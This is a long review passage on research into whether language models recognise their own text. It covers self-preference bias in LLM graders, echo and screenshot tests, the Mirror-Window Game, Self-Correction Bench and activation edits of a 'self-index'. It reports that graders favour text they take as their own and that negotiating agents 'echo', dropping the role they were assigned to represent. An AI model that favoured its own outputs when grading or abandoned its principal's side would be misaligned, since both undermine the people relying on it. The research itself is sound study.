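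The self-recognition task in *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tests 18 models on 15 abilities, has the same limitation. In this task, taken from Laine and colleagues, a model sees a human original and a continuation and has to choose the one it more likely wrote. Guessing gives 50%. People got everything right in a pilot, so the researchers fixed the human score at 100%. They report that people are far ahead of the typical model in self-awareness, but part of that gap comes from the fixed score.

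Another approach is to mix writing by two models in the same text. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had a model write a story, which another model usually changed in part, and then asked the first model to find any change. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied widely between pairs of models. It was lower for longer stories and for changes near the beginning or end. A change may stand out because it clashes with the plot or the surrounding sentences, which any careful reader could notice. The experiment would show that authorship matters only if the first model found changes more often than a model that had written neither part.

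### Do graders favour their own text?

The correlation Panickssery and colleagues found between recognition and self-preference doesn't show that one causes the other. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model's preference for a certain style may shape both how it writes and how it rates text. It would then rate its own text highly even if it couldn't identify the text as its own.

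Wataoka and colleagues (2024) suggested that graders tend to prefer their own texts because they prefer any text they find easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by sorting texts into four groups by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. If predictability were the full explanation, graders would not favour their own texts within the most predictable group. They still did on a coding benchmark, where the ratio used to measure self-preference was 1.48 (1 means no self-preference). On a health benchmark the ratio was only 1.03. Self-preference was also stronger for texts that the grader recognised as its own.

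Some apparent self-preference is probably bad grading. If a grader can't tell which of two answers is correct, it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared such votes with a control baseline across 37,448 pairs of answers. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference went beyond the baseline, though some self-preference persisted in tasks such as translation and following instructions.

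St. Amand and colleagues provide the best evidence that recognition can cause self-preference. They trained models to recognise their own text, then used them as graders. After training on pairs of chat replies, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B mostly shifted towards ranking its own answers lower.

This might only mean that the training made the graders more sensitive to style. To test this, the researchers also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own. It then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, so its preference followed the text it had learned to claim. But the training may simply have taught the model to pick Qwen's text whatever the question was.

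Simply telling a grader who wrote a text can also change its rating. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested this with both true and false labels. In one set of ratings, graders gave their own texts an average of 5.16 when told the texts were theirs and 4.60 when told another model had written them. For texts by other models, the corresponding averages were 5.09 and 4.52. The stated author changed the average by more than half a point, and the real author by less than a tenth of a point. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* similarly found that models' preferences followed whatever identity the researchers gave them, even a false one.

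These results suggest that a grader can favour a text because it identifies the text as its own, even if the grader didn't write it. They don't establish how often graders recognise their own text in practice.

### Newer models

Models have become much better at identifying where a text comes from. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five recent models to name the author of each text, without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 59%. Guessing has no fixed score without a list, but it would be far below 98%.

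Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 rarely identified the exact model that wrote a text. Fable 5.2 did so for 11% of all the texts and Opus 5.5 for 6%. When they were wrong, they usually named an older model from the same company. Opus 5.5 was right about half of the texts by the three oldest models and none of those by the 24 models released in 2026. This would make sense if models learn one another's styles from the internet, where little text by new models has appeared yet. A new model may therefore recognise its predecessors' writing more easily than its own.

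These results don't conflict as sharply as they seem to with those of Bai and colleagues a year earlier, who asked which exact model wrote a text. Both experiments found that models are poor at answering that question. The best three of the newer models can identify the company if it is Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but they were right about only 12% to 35% of the texts by the other eight companies' models. The other two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, still mostly named OpenAI or Anthropic.

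Desai and colleagues asked models who wrote a text, not whether they had written it themselves, but the results bear on both questions. Across the three companies, Gemini 4 Argon was almost as accurate as Opus 5.5 (97.5% against 97.8%). If a Claude model needed special access to itself to recognise Claude's writing, other companies' models should find it much harder. The two models also picked out similar features of each company's style, such as GPT models' hedged claims in news articles and Claude models' spaces around dashes. A model may recognise its own style the same way it recognises any other, from having read a lot of it.

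Similar styles can also lead models to misidentify an author. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's outputs. If such training explains the result, a Claude model that attributes a Kimi text to itself is wrong about the author but may have judged the style quite accurately.

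### Which self?

Whether a model has recognised its own text depends on whether "its own" means written by that exact version or by any model in the same family. If Opus 5.5 attributes a story it wrote to an older Claude model, the answer is correct only under the broader definition.

The same problem arises within a single model, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can produce many voices. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write news summaries in the voices of 22 characters, then asked the model, in its default role as an assistant, whether it had written them. The model gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to having written the pirate's. The same weights produced both, so if "own" refers to the weights, the model's answer about the pirate's summaries was wrong. If "own" refers to the assistant,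 that answer was right, and the one about the librarian's summaries was arguably wrong.

The characters then judged their own and one another's summaries. On average, a character gave a probability of 0.78 to having written its own, and no other character was as likely to claim them. Claims between characters were often lopsided. For example, the pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30.

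For the characters least like the assistant, the best predictor of these claims was a difference in entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are:

ΔH = H(assistant reading the text) − H(character reading the text)

A large difference means that the model predicts the text more confidently as the character than as the assistant. The pirate, for example, tended to claim texts that the model predicted more easily as a pirate than as the assistant. When other characters replaced the assistant in this formula, its predictions usually got worse. The assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

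The paper concludes that the other characters use the assistant as a standard for judging whether a text is theirs. This is plausible, since post-training mainly shapes the assistant. G. and Lindsey likewise found that entropy was lowest when the default assistant both wrote and read a text. But the evidence on authorship claims consists of correlations in a single model, and the formula worked poorly for characters that resemble the assistant.

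A model can also run as many identical copies at once, and whether it calls a copy "me" depends on its training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Different versions learned that it meant their weights, the running process, their family of models, their goal or their preferences. Before this training, the models said that an identical copy running elsewhere was "me" in fewer than 1% of their responses. Afterwards, the versions that learned "I" meant their weights said so 70% of the time, those that learned it meant their preferences did so 83% of the time, and those that learned it meant the running process never did.

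Hao and Ho's results complicate tests of self-recognition, although they didn't ask the models to recognise any text. If a model identifies with the running process and reads a text that the same weights produced yesterday, it could recognise the style and still truthfully say "I didn't write this." An experimenter who marks that answer as an error would be measuring what the model means by "I" as well as what it recognises. The experimenter therefore has to specify whether the question is about text written in this conversation, by this version of the model, or by any model in the family.

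If two copies of a language model receive the same request under the same settings, each is equally likely to produce any given answer, so the text alone can't show which copy wrote it. Ardoin and colleagues added a different random pattern to each copy's activations as it wrote, and a trained classifier could then usually tell the copies' texts apart. Without such a mark, a copy needs evidence from outside the text to recognise its own writing, such as a record of the conversation or a sign that what it reads depends on what it has just written.

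## Do models notice when their own words are handed back to them?

In July 2025, a writer posted a test online that uses the record an ordinary chat keeps of what the model wrote. The tester starts a conversation, copies the model's reply and sends it back as the next user message without any explanation, as in the earlier example of the pasted basil sentence. The test covered 12 models in 48 conversations.

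The writer counted it as recognition when a model said, without being asked, that the message was its own. A Claude Sonnet model, for example, replied that it recognised its response "from just now", and Claude Haiku 3.5 pointed out that the user had copied its message. By the writer's count, seven or eight models did this consistently, and not all of them were Claude models. However, an average of four conversations per model is weak evidence of consistency.

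The writer was reacting to the security-question test by Davidson and colleagues, and compared it to giving people amnesia and then asking them to find their own answers among strangers'. The comparison is fair, but it means that this test and the echo test measure different abilities. Davidson and colleagues tested whether models recognize their own answers, while a model can pass the echo test by noticing a repetition, so success on one test doesn't cast doubt on a finding of failure on the other.

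The writer also argued that Gallup needed the dye in his mirror test only because chimpanzees can't tell anyone that they recognise themselves. One commenter disagreed, with good reason. A chimpanzee that sees the dye learns something about its own face that it couldn't have found out otherwise, and then acts on it, whereas the pasted message contains only what is already in the model's context.

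### A few lines of code

Other commenters objected that a few lines of Python or Perl could pass the test, using the same kind of comparison that would catch the pasted basil sentence. Such a program has no model of itself, so the remark can't be evidence of one. A language model could also have learned the pattern from its training text, where people who hear their own words repeated often answer "that's what I just said". The "I" in the model's reply would then be part of a learned phrase.

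The writer replied that the user label only marks a message as coming from the user, and the model has to discover for itself that the message contains its own words. The writer added that nobody had trained the models for this task or asked them to do it, while the Perl program could do nothing else. The writer also argued that people, too, recognise faces such as their mothers' by matching patterns, and nobody concludes that this isn't real recognition.

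A model that comments on the repetition must have connected two messages with different labels, and it made the comment when it could have said many other things. But it has found only that a user message matches an assistant message. To turn this into "you copied my message", it only needs to treat "assistant" as "me". It is also hard to be sure that nobody trained the models to do this, because AI companies don't publish all their training data. Users often paste a chatbot's reply back to it, so the data may well include examples.

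The commenters are right that the remark alone isn't evidence of a self-model. But their program doesn't show how the language models produced the remark, just as the babybot that learned to kick doesn't show how infants learn.

The post didn't report two comparisons that would have made the test more informative. The tester could resend the user's own earlier message, which should lead a model to say that the user is repeating themselves. The tester could also paste another model's answer to the same question. A model that claimed both of these messages as its own would be reacting to repetition, or to anything that sounded like an assistant.

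A model may detect the repetition without mentioning it, treating the copy as a mistake by the user or as a request to say more.

Oktar, Okur and Turkan (2020) had earlier proposed a more demanding test in *Self-recognition in conversational agents*. It builds on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is a person or a machine. They suggested that the judge could act as a "textual mirror" by pasting the machine's replies back to it. The machine would then have to decide whether it was in contact with someone else, a mimicker or itself. The researchers argued that a machine able to do this would have, or could acquire, something like an inner voice.

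Including the mimicker improves the test because a mimicker and a mirror can return the same words. To tell them apart, the machine would need to look for delays or mistakes, or try to catch the mimicker out, as the toddlers in Meltzoff's experiments did with the adults who copied them. However, Oktar and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Ned Block's objection to the Turing test, that a machine could pass by looking up its replies in a huge store of sensible conversations. The same objection applies to a test that uses a single pasted message, which a much smaller program could pass.

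### Controlling a picture

Before the echo test, people ran a similar test with images. In a version Josh Whiton popularized in 2024, the tester sends a chatbot a screenshot of their current conversation and asks it to describe the image. Most of the models he tried soon identified it as their own chat.

*ChatGPT can learn indirect control* (2024) describes a game in which the player told ChatGPT that he would send an image with every message, following a secret rule, and that ChatGPT had to make the image contain the names of the seven days of the week. Each image was a screenshot of the current chat window, so ChatGPT could win by writing the names in a reply. After the first image, ChatGPT assumed that the picture was fixed and suggested editing it. After the second it asked for a hint, and after the third it worked out the rule. It succeeded in three of four games.

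Describing a screenshot requires a model to read it and perhaps recognise the layout of a chat. Controlling what appears in one requires the model to connect what it writes with what comes back, which is much closer to detecting contingency. But ChatGPT could also win without making that connection. In one later attempt, it listed the days while telling the player to add them with an image editor, so the next screenshot contained them. One commenter pointed out that ChatGPT can only write, so writing the required words is an obvious thing to try.

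Readers who repeated the game found that ChatGPT seemed to fail when they cropped out the name "ChatGPT" above its messages. When the original player sent screenshots from a parallel conversation, ChatGPT mistook them for screenshots of the current one. This was a rough yoked control, since the screenshots showed a similar exchange but didn't depend on what ChatGPT wrote in the current one. The player concluded that most of the effect came from ChatGPT recognising its name.

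That conclusion may be too strong. Another reader sent images of the message text alone and got one failure, one accidental win and one game in which ChatGPT understood the rule. Others replaced the screenshots with pasted text and reported that GPT-4 still won, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet won on its first try with or without the names. Each test involved at most a handful of games, so the results show that a model can sometimes win without seeing its name, but not how often.

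Claude Opus won this game quickly but explained the rule in an unusual way. It said that whatever text it wrote would be added to the next image, and did not mention screenshots of the conversation. The player who tested it thought it understood less than GPT-4 did. But Opus had correctly described how the image depended on its own output, so a model can detect this contingency without recognising its own conversation. An infant might similarly learn that kicking moves a mobile without noticing the ribbon that ties its leg to the mobile.

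### Playing against "yourself"

A model may also behave differently if someone simply tells it that it is dealing with itself. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with a public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive ten points each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally:

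payoff = (10 − C) + (1.6 × T) / 2

C is the player's own contribution and T is the total. If both players contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points, and if neither contributes, each keeps 10. But a player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so each does better by keeping its points and relying on the other to contribute.

The experimenters paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. In some games, they told each model that it was playing another AI agent. In others, they falsely told it that it was playing a model with its own name. They also either told the models to prioritise the common good, told them to prioritise their own payoff, or gave them only the rules. Each combination ran for 100 games.

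In a second version, the experimenters reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasoning and no longer reminded the models every round whom they were playing. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when a model was told it was playing itself, in games where both players had the same instruction.

| Model | Common good, first version | Common good, second version | Own payoff, first version | Own payoff, second version |
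|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first version, models told to serve the common good became less generous towards "themselves", while those told to serve their own interests became more generous. Most models showed a gap of two or three points in the opening round, before they had seen any of the other player's moves. Long and Teplica suggest that the models may have expected an opponent with similar reasoning abilities, though the models rarely mentioned this in their written reasoning.

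Most of these differences nearly disappeared in the second version, and some reversed. The constant reminders may have caused part of the original effect. Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on them, and in one game complained about "the SEVENTH reminder". In a third version, four copies of the same model actually played one another. With the common-good instruction, Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when it was told the others were copies of itself, the opposite of its behavior in the two-player games.

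The experiment shows that a claim about the other player's identity can change how a model plays, but the direction of the change depends heavily on the set-up. Telling GPT-4o that it was playing "GPT-4o" rather than "another AI agent" also changed two things at once, because it identified the other player both as the same model and as a particular model with a reputation. Telling GPT-4o that it was playing a named model from another company would have separated the two. Despite the paper's title, the models did not have to recognise anything. They saw only how the other player's contributions affected the scores, so they had very little chance to discover that the experimenters had lied.

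### Agents that start to copy each other

When two models talk to each other, the text each receives as user input sounds much like its own. Sometimes one model starts speaking as if it had the other's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one model play a customer and another a seller, each with its own goals and private information, in hotel bookings, car sales and supply negotiations. In one example, the model playing the customer began to talk like the hotel and offered a package, and the model playing the hotel accepted it without mentioning the switch.

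This "echoing" is a change of role and doesn't require the agent to repeat exact words. GPT-4o read the conversations and judged whether an agent had abandoned its role, agreeing with human reviewers on about 91% of a sample of 150. Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was involved in echoing in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on the setting, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less on average than those that didn't (32.8% against 37.7%), and more reasoning made no difference.

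Echoing began at around the eighth turn on average, and customer agents echoed much more often than seller agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training may favour the seller's kind of role. This is plausible, since chat models spend most of their training helping users, while a customer agent has to act as the one who wants something. An agent may then drift back towards the helpful role as the conversation moves further from its original instructions. But the researchers did not examine the models' internal workings, so other explanations remain possible, such as a general tendency to copy the style of recent messages.

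Echoing persisted even when agents were explicitly instructed to represent only the customer's interests. The most effective change was to make each agent fill in two fields at every turn, one for its role and one for its message. The software passed only the message to the other agent, so the role field served as a repeated reminder to the agent that wrote it. This reduced echoing to about 9% among GPT and Claude models. The Gemini models, which included the worst performer, couldn't use the format, so comparing 9% with the overall average would exaggerate the benefit.

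Throughout these conversations, each agent's own messages were correctly labeled as assistant and its partner's as user, even after an agent began to speak as the hotel. Correct labels were not enough to keep the agents in their roles. The other agent also did not always object when its partner started to sound like it. Since 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed deal, a company that checked only whether its agent had booked a room would miss most cases of echoing.

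### A mirror and a window

The echo test leaves the model's labelled message in its context, which makes the task easy. In 2026, a group of researchers tried to remove this advantage with the Mirror-Window Game. They had considered copying the dye test more directly, by inserting something odd into text under the assistant label and seeing whether the model noticed. Zhu and colleagues had done something similar by changing parts of a model's story. But a model might notice such a change because it is familiar with its own style, or because its developers trained it to watch for prefills that try to manipulate it.

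In the game, the model writes one token per turn, usually a single word. The software then shows it two tokens, labelled Source 1 and Source 2. One is the token the model just wrote (the mirror), and the other comes from somewhere else (the window). Both appear in the assistant's part of the conversation, so the role label doesn't reveal which is the model's own. The model's source keeps the same number throughout the game. At each turn, the model can write another token or use its only guess at which source is its own by writing "1" or "2". It must guess by the twentieth turn. Random guessing is right half the time.

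The instructions explain all this but don't suggest a strategy. The researchers had two in mind:

- Marking: the model writes something so unusual that it can later infer that only a player trying to stand out would have written it. It might write "Quetzalcoatl7", for example, or its own name.
- Message passing: the model uses its source to send itself a message over several turns, such as "I'm", "the", "mirror".

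Both strategies require the model to predict what information it won't have on the next turn and, later, to infer what message it would have tried to leave for itself. The researchers considered this planning better evidence of self-awareness than a correct guess.

### From easy windows to hard ones

The difficulty depends on what the window shows. If it shows random tokens, any good model can reject them as nonsense. If it repeats every token the model writes, nobody could tell the two sources apart because they are identical. The researchers tried a series of windows between these extremes. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.6 did when it could reason before each turn.

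| What the window shows | What could give it away | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Words that various models chose when asked simply to write a token | A different vocabulary | Nearly perfect |
| Words that Opus itself chose when asked simply to write a token | No sign that the writer is playing a game | Still strong |
| Words from Opus's earlier games, in random order | No connection between one word and the next | Still strong |
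| Words from another model that continues the window's pattern | Sticking too closely to one theme | Still strong |
| Words from another model that can see both sources | Small differences in theme and order | Still strong |
| The same, but with older words replaced by copies of Opus's own | Only the latest one to three words differ | Chance |

Opus tended to choose ornate words such as "Kaleidoscope", "Luminescence" and "Ephemeral". When the window showed "Cascade", "Harmony" and "Velvet", it reasoned that the longer, more elaborate words sounded more like its own and guessed correctly. It was recognizing its own style, which requires no special signal. OpenAI's models lost their advantage as soon as the window contained words they might have chosen themselves.

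Opus without reasoning kept winning a little longer, partly because it wrote words that suited the game, such as "Interesting" and "Reflection". It failed when the window used words from its earlier games. With reasoning, Opus could still win because those words came in random order, while its own words followed from one another. When a live model continued the window's words instead, Opus noticed that they were too consistent.

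The last window in the table removed most of this evidence. At each turn, the software rewrote the window's history so that its older words matched the mirror's exactly. Opus might write five words and see the first three under both sources, with only the last two different, so it could never collect a long enough list to compare the styles. A mark would still have worked, because the newest mark appeared under only one source, but Opus rarely used marks and didn't always recognise the ones it used.

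In one game, Opus wrote "Testing" and then "Mirror". It later reasoned that these words looked like those of a player examining the game, and picked the right source. In another, it wrote "Defenestration" and then "Quizzaciously", while the window showed "Ephemeral" and "Petrichor". Opus had chosen its words to stand out, but on the next turn it decided they were too odd to be its own and picked the window.

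Fewer than one in ten of Opus's games contained a word that might have been a deliberate mark. These words were more common in the harder conditions, and Opus seemed to do better in the games that contained them. But each condition had only 4 to 19 such words, too few to show that marking helped.

Two other versions also brought Opus down to chance. One used a second copy of Opus playing the same game from its own side. This version is nearly impossible by design, since each copy has the same habits and the same reason to stand out. The other used a live window that Opus could normally beat, but the instructions said the window was another copy of Opus. The stylistic differences should still have been available, since this statement didn't make the window's words any more similar to Opus's. Opus may have stopped relying on those differences, which would fit the idea that it usually won by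 judging which words sounded like its own. It may also have changed what it wrote.

### Marks that nobody reads

GPT-5.4, by contrast, used apparent marks in more than 70% of its games, including "zyzzyva", "zxqv9" and a picture of a mirror. Its reasoning often included a plan to write something it could identify later. But its accuracy was at chance whether or not it had left a mark.

In one game, GPT-5.4 wrote "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph" beside a window that showed "Serendipity", "Aurora" and "Zenith". It then reasoned that it would normally choose a word like "Nebula" or "Aurora", and picked the window. It was probably right about its usual habits, but it should have considered what it would write to be recognised rather than what it would write if someone simply wanted a word.

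The researchers read hundreds of games and found no attempts at message passing. They concluded that even the best models failed their test, although they thought Opus's occasional marks might be early signs of the right strategy. The models' reasons are somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't show users the exact reasoning. The results all come from models available in early 2026. Newer models are much better at identifying which company's model wrote a text, so they may do better against the easier windows. That skill would help much less when only the last word or two differ.

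### No feeling of having written it

The main limit of the game is that on each new turn, the software gives the model two words without marking which was its own, and leaves out its earlier reasoning. In several games, Opus wrote that it couldn't remember its last word and had to work out what it would have chosen.

An infant whose legs are hidden by a bib, as in Bahrick and Watson's experiment, can still feel its own kicks, so it doesn't have to judge which of two kicks is more typical of it. Toddlers who test an adult by suddenly changing their movements also know that they made the change. GPT-5.4 made the equivalent of a sudden, strange movement, but then had no information about whether it had moved.

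So the game doesn't really test whether a model can detect contingency. To measure how often an event follows an action, a player needs a record of both, and the game supplies only the events. A player could get around this by following a rule it would likely think of again. For example, it might always write a word that begins with the last letter of the previous word from Source 1, then check which source's words fit the rule. But it would still be reconstructing its choices.

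Another experiment tests this reconstruction more directly. A model answers a question, the software removes the answer, and the model has to give a different one. To succeed every time, it would have to predict what it had said and avoid it. Because a model might change its answer simply because it was asked again, the researchers compared this with a version that told the model only that its response had been lost. Newer and larger models were more likely to change their answers when the task required it, but the improvement was modest.

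Chance performance against the hardest window is therefore good evidence that early-2026 models could not reliably plan a signal and read it later. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can notice that a user's messages depend on theirs, because in an ordinary chat a model's own words stay in its context and it can compare the two. Putting those words back in the model's context during the game would let it check for this dependence, but would also bring back the labels that the game was designed to remove.

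## Does a model treat a message differently when it is labelled as its own?

The Mirror-Window Game removed the labels to test what a model could do without them. An experimenter can instead change only the label on a text, so that the wording can't explain any difference in the model's behaviour.

### The same mistake under two labels

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried this with mistakes. A user asks what 1 + 1 is. In one version, the experimenter prefills the assistant's turn with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. In Tsui's example, the model lets the mistake stand in the first version and corrects it in the second. It can clearly do the arithmetic, so Tsui measured how much of this ability disappears when the mistake is under the assistant label:

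blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake under the assistant label) / (accuracy with it under the user label)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the mistake, but only 28% when the assistant does, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. Across 14 openly available models that don't reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

The label therefore matters a great deal, but perhaps only because models have learned from their training data that assistants don't correct themselves. Tsui found almost no examples of such corrections in ordinary training data. Training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training.

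The two versions also differ in more than the label, because the model is partway through its turn in one and starting a new turn in the other. Tsui therefore draws a conclusion only about the effect of conversational role, not about authorship.

### One text in three roles

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by placing a complete message in the conversation and following it with the same user message each time. They used 150 short descriptions, such as one of a ledger page with three entries. The descriptions contained no instructions and no "I" or "you". Each one appeared as an assistant message, a user message and a system message.

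At each layer, Li and colleagues averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes there) over the message and measured how far apart the three versions were. If D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to each of them, the distance ratio for the assistant version is:

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

Suppose at one layer the user and system versions are 2 units apart, while the assistant version is 8 units from the user version and 10 from the system version. R_A is then 2/9, or 0.22. The same calculation gives 10/5 = 2.00 for the user version and 8/6 = 1.33 for the system version. The assistant version has the lowest ratio because it is far from the other two, which are close together.

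Li and colleagues counted a layer if the assistant version had the lowest ratio for at least 80% of the 75 descriptions set aside for testing. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third meets this standard, either on the message itself or where the model begins its answer.

This rule tests whether the difference is consistent but not whether it is large. The assistant version has the lowest ratio whenever the user and system versions are the closest pair, so distances of 9, 9.5 and 9.5 would also pass. The researchers needed other measures to test whether the difference had any effect.

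### Predictions and persistence

One of these measures is how much the label changes the model's predictions. Li and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities that a model computed for the description under different labels, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of token x under the two labels, and the sum covers all tokens. The result is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. The researchers divided the divergence between the assistant version and the other two by the divergence between the user and system versions. A ratio above 1 means the assistant label changes the predictions more than switching between the other two labels does.

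The median ratio was 5.1 for models that had a self-index and could also identify who had written a message. It was 1.3 for models that had only the index, and 0.46 for models with neither.

In theory, this ratio should be about 1/R_A² at the last layer, so the invented R_A of 0.22 would give a ratio of about 20. The real models followed this pattern closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This match is a useful check, but it isn't independent evidence of a self-index, because a model computes its predictions from the numbers in its last layer.

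The other measure is how long the label's effect lasts. A label might change how a model represents the first few words and then matter less as the model reads on. Li and colleagues compared the first third of each message with the last third:

share kept = √(C_last / C_first)

C is the part of the squared difference between two versions that is common to descriptions with different wording. Because C is squared, the share of the difference kept is the square root of the ratio, so a fall from 16 to 4 gives 0.5. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others kept 0.99 of its size, while the difference between the user and system versions kept only 0.50.

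For comparison, the researchers also changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the description, such as "hospital" to "school". In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect of this change kept 0.39 of its size. In models that could say who wrote a message, changing an ordinary word altered the predictions only 8% as much as switching between the user and assistant labels. In models with neither ability, the figure was 81%, so the assistant label mattered little more than an ordinary word.

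### Which models can say who wrote a message?

Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index. Li and colleagues also asked every model, "Who wrote the message before this question?" and let it choose between itself, the user and the system. A model passed if its rate of answering "you" (the assistant) was at least 0.10 higher for assistant messages than for either user or system messages. Seven models passed, and all seven had a self-index.

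If passing had nothing to do with the index, the probability that all seven would be among the 13 models with one is:

C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

C(13, 7) is the number of ways to choose seven models from 13. The calculation treats the models as independent, but the seven include two Qwen3.8 models and two OpenAI gpt-oss models. Related models probably share traits, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 0.004 suggests.

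The table shows how often the seven models answered "you", with one other model for comparison. The first row gives Qwen3.8-27B's probability of answering "you" without reasoning. The next five models reasoned before they answered, but MiMo and Moonlight did not.

| Model | Self-index | "You" for assistant messages | "You" for other messages, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 0.77 | 0.07 |
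| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Yes | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | Yes | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | Yes | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | No | 0.66 | 0.59 |

EXAONE passed although it failed to claim 83% of the assistant messages. Moonlight did not pass, but its probability of answering "you" was higher for the assistant version of 136 of the 150 descriptions. If the required margin had been 0.05 instead of 0.10, Moonlight would have passed without a self-index. If a self-index had required 70% of descriptions instead of 80%, Moonlight would have had one. The two abilities seem to go together, but the finding that no model passes without a self-index depends partly on these thresholds.

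Whether a model has a self-index can also depend on the order of the conversation. In the main test, the description came first, so the assistant appeared to speak before the user had asked anything. Li and colleagues also tested 17 models, most of them the same ones, with a user request before the description. Five passed, and again all five had a self-index. One was Google's Gemma-4-31B, which had claimed at most 3% of assistant messages in the main test and had no self-index there.

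### Editing the difference

To find out whether models use the self-index when they answer, Li and colleagues edited it in six models. They tested one of these both with and without reasoning, which made seven set-ups. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a message differed most. A direction here is a weighted combination of the numbers in that layer. They then made this change:

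x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here x is the model's representation of a token under one label, y is its representation of that token under the other label, and B contains the eight directions. The edit replaces x's values along those directions with y's and leaves the rest of x unchanged.

When the researchers gave an assistant message the values of the user version, every set-up answered "you" at most 7% of the time. When they did the reverse and gave a user message the assistant values, every set-up claimed more of the user's messages as its own, but the size of the increase varied widely. Before the edit, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning claimed 4% of user messages and 80% of assistant messages. The edit closed 65% of that gap, so the model claimed about half of the user's messages. In GLM-5.3-Flash, the edit closed only 9% of the gap.

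The edits did not damage the models' other abilities. They could still report the last number in the message and multiply two unrelated numbers at least 93% of the time.

As a control, the researchers made the same swap along eight random directions, which changed the rate of "you" by at most 0.15. That is a small change for Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-120b, but not for models that rarely answered "you" to begin with. In the first set of random directions, the swap closed 36% of the gap for MiMo and 21% for EXAONE, so the evidence from these two models is less convincing.

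Random directions also contain much less of the difference between the two versions, so this control changes the model less than the real edit does. Tsui used a stricter control in two smaller models. He found a direction that separated mistakes under the assistant label from the same mistakes under the user label. Pushing a model towards the user side made it correct more of the assistant's mistakes, while an equally strong push in a random direction mostly did not. Under the strongest push, one model sometimes wrote the marker for a new assistant turn before it corrected the mistake, as if the user had just spoken.

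### A guessing game

A model might answer a question about authorship correctly without using that information for anything else. To test this, Li and colleagues had models play a number-guessing game in which the author of a message matters but nobody asks about it. A "setter" thinks of a number and a "guesser" tries to find it. In one message, the writer claims to be the setter, for example by saying "I'm the setter for this game." If that message has the assistant label, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead." If it has the user label, the model should guess a number.

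The researchers decided in advance to edit a model only if it could play eight games properly without edits. MiMo and EXAONE could not, because they almost always acted as the setter, even when the user had just claimed that role. So two of the models that passed the authorship question did not use the label when they had to act on it.

The researchers tried two versions of the instructions. The table shows, in percentage points, how the edits changed the share of games in which each model acted as the setter. One combination is missing because gpt-oss-120b failed a control question under the first version.

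| Model | Instructions | Assistant message given user values | User message given assistant values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | First | 0 | +5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | Second | 0 | +25 |
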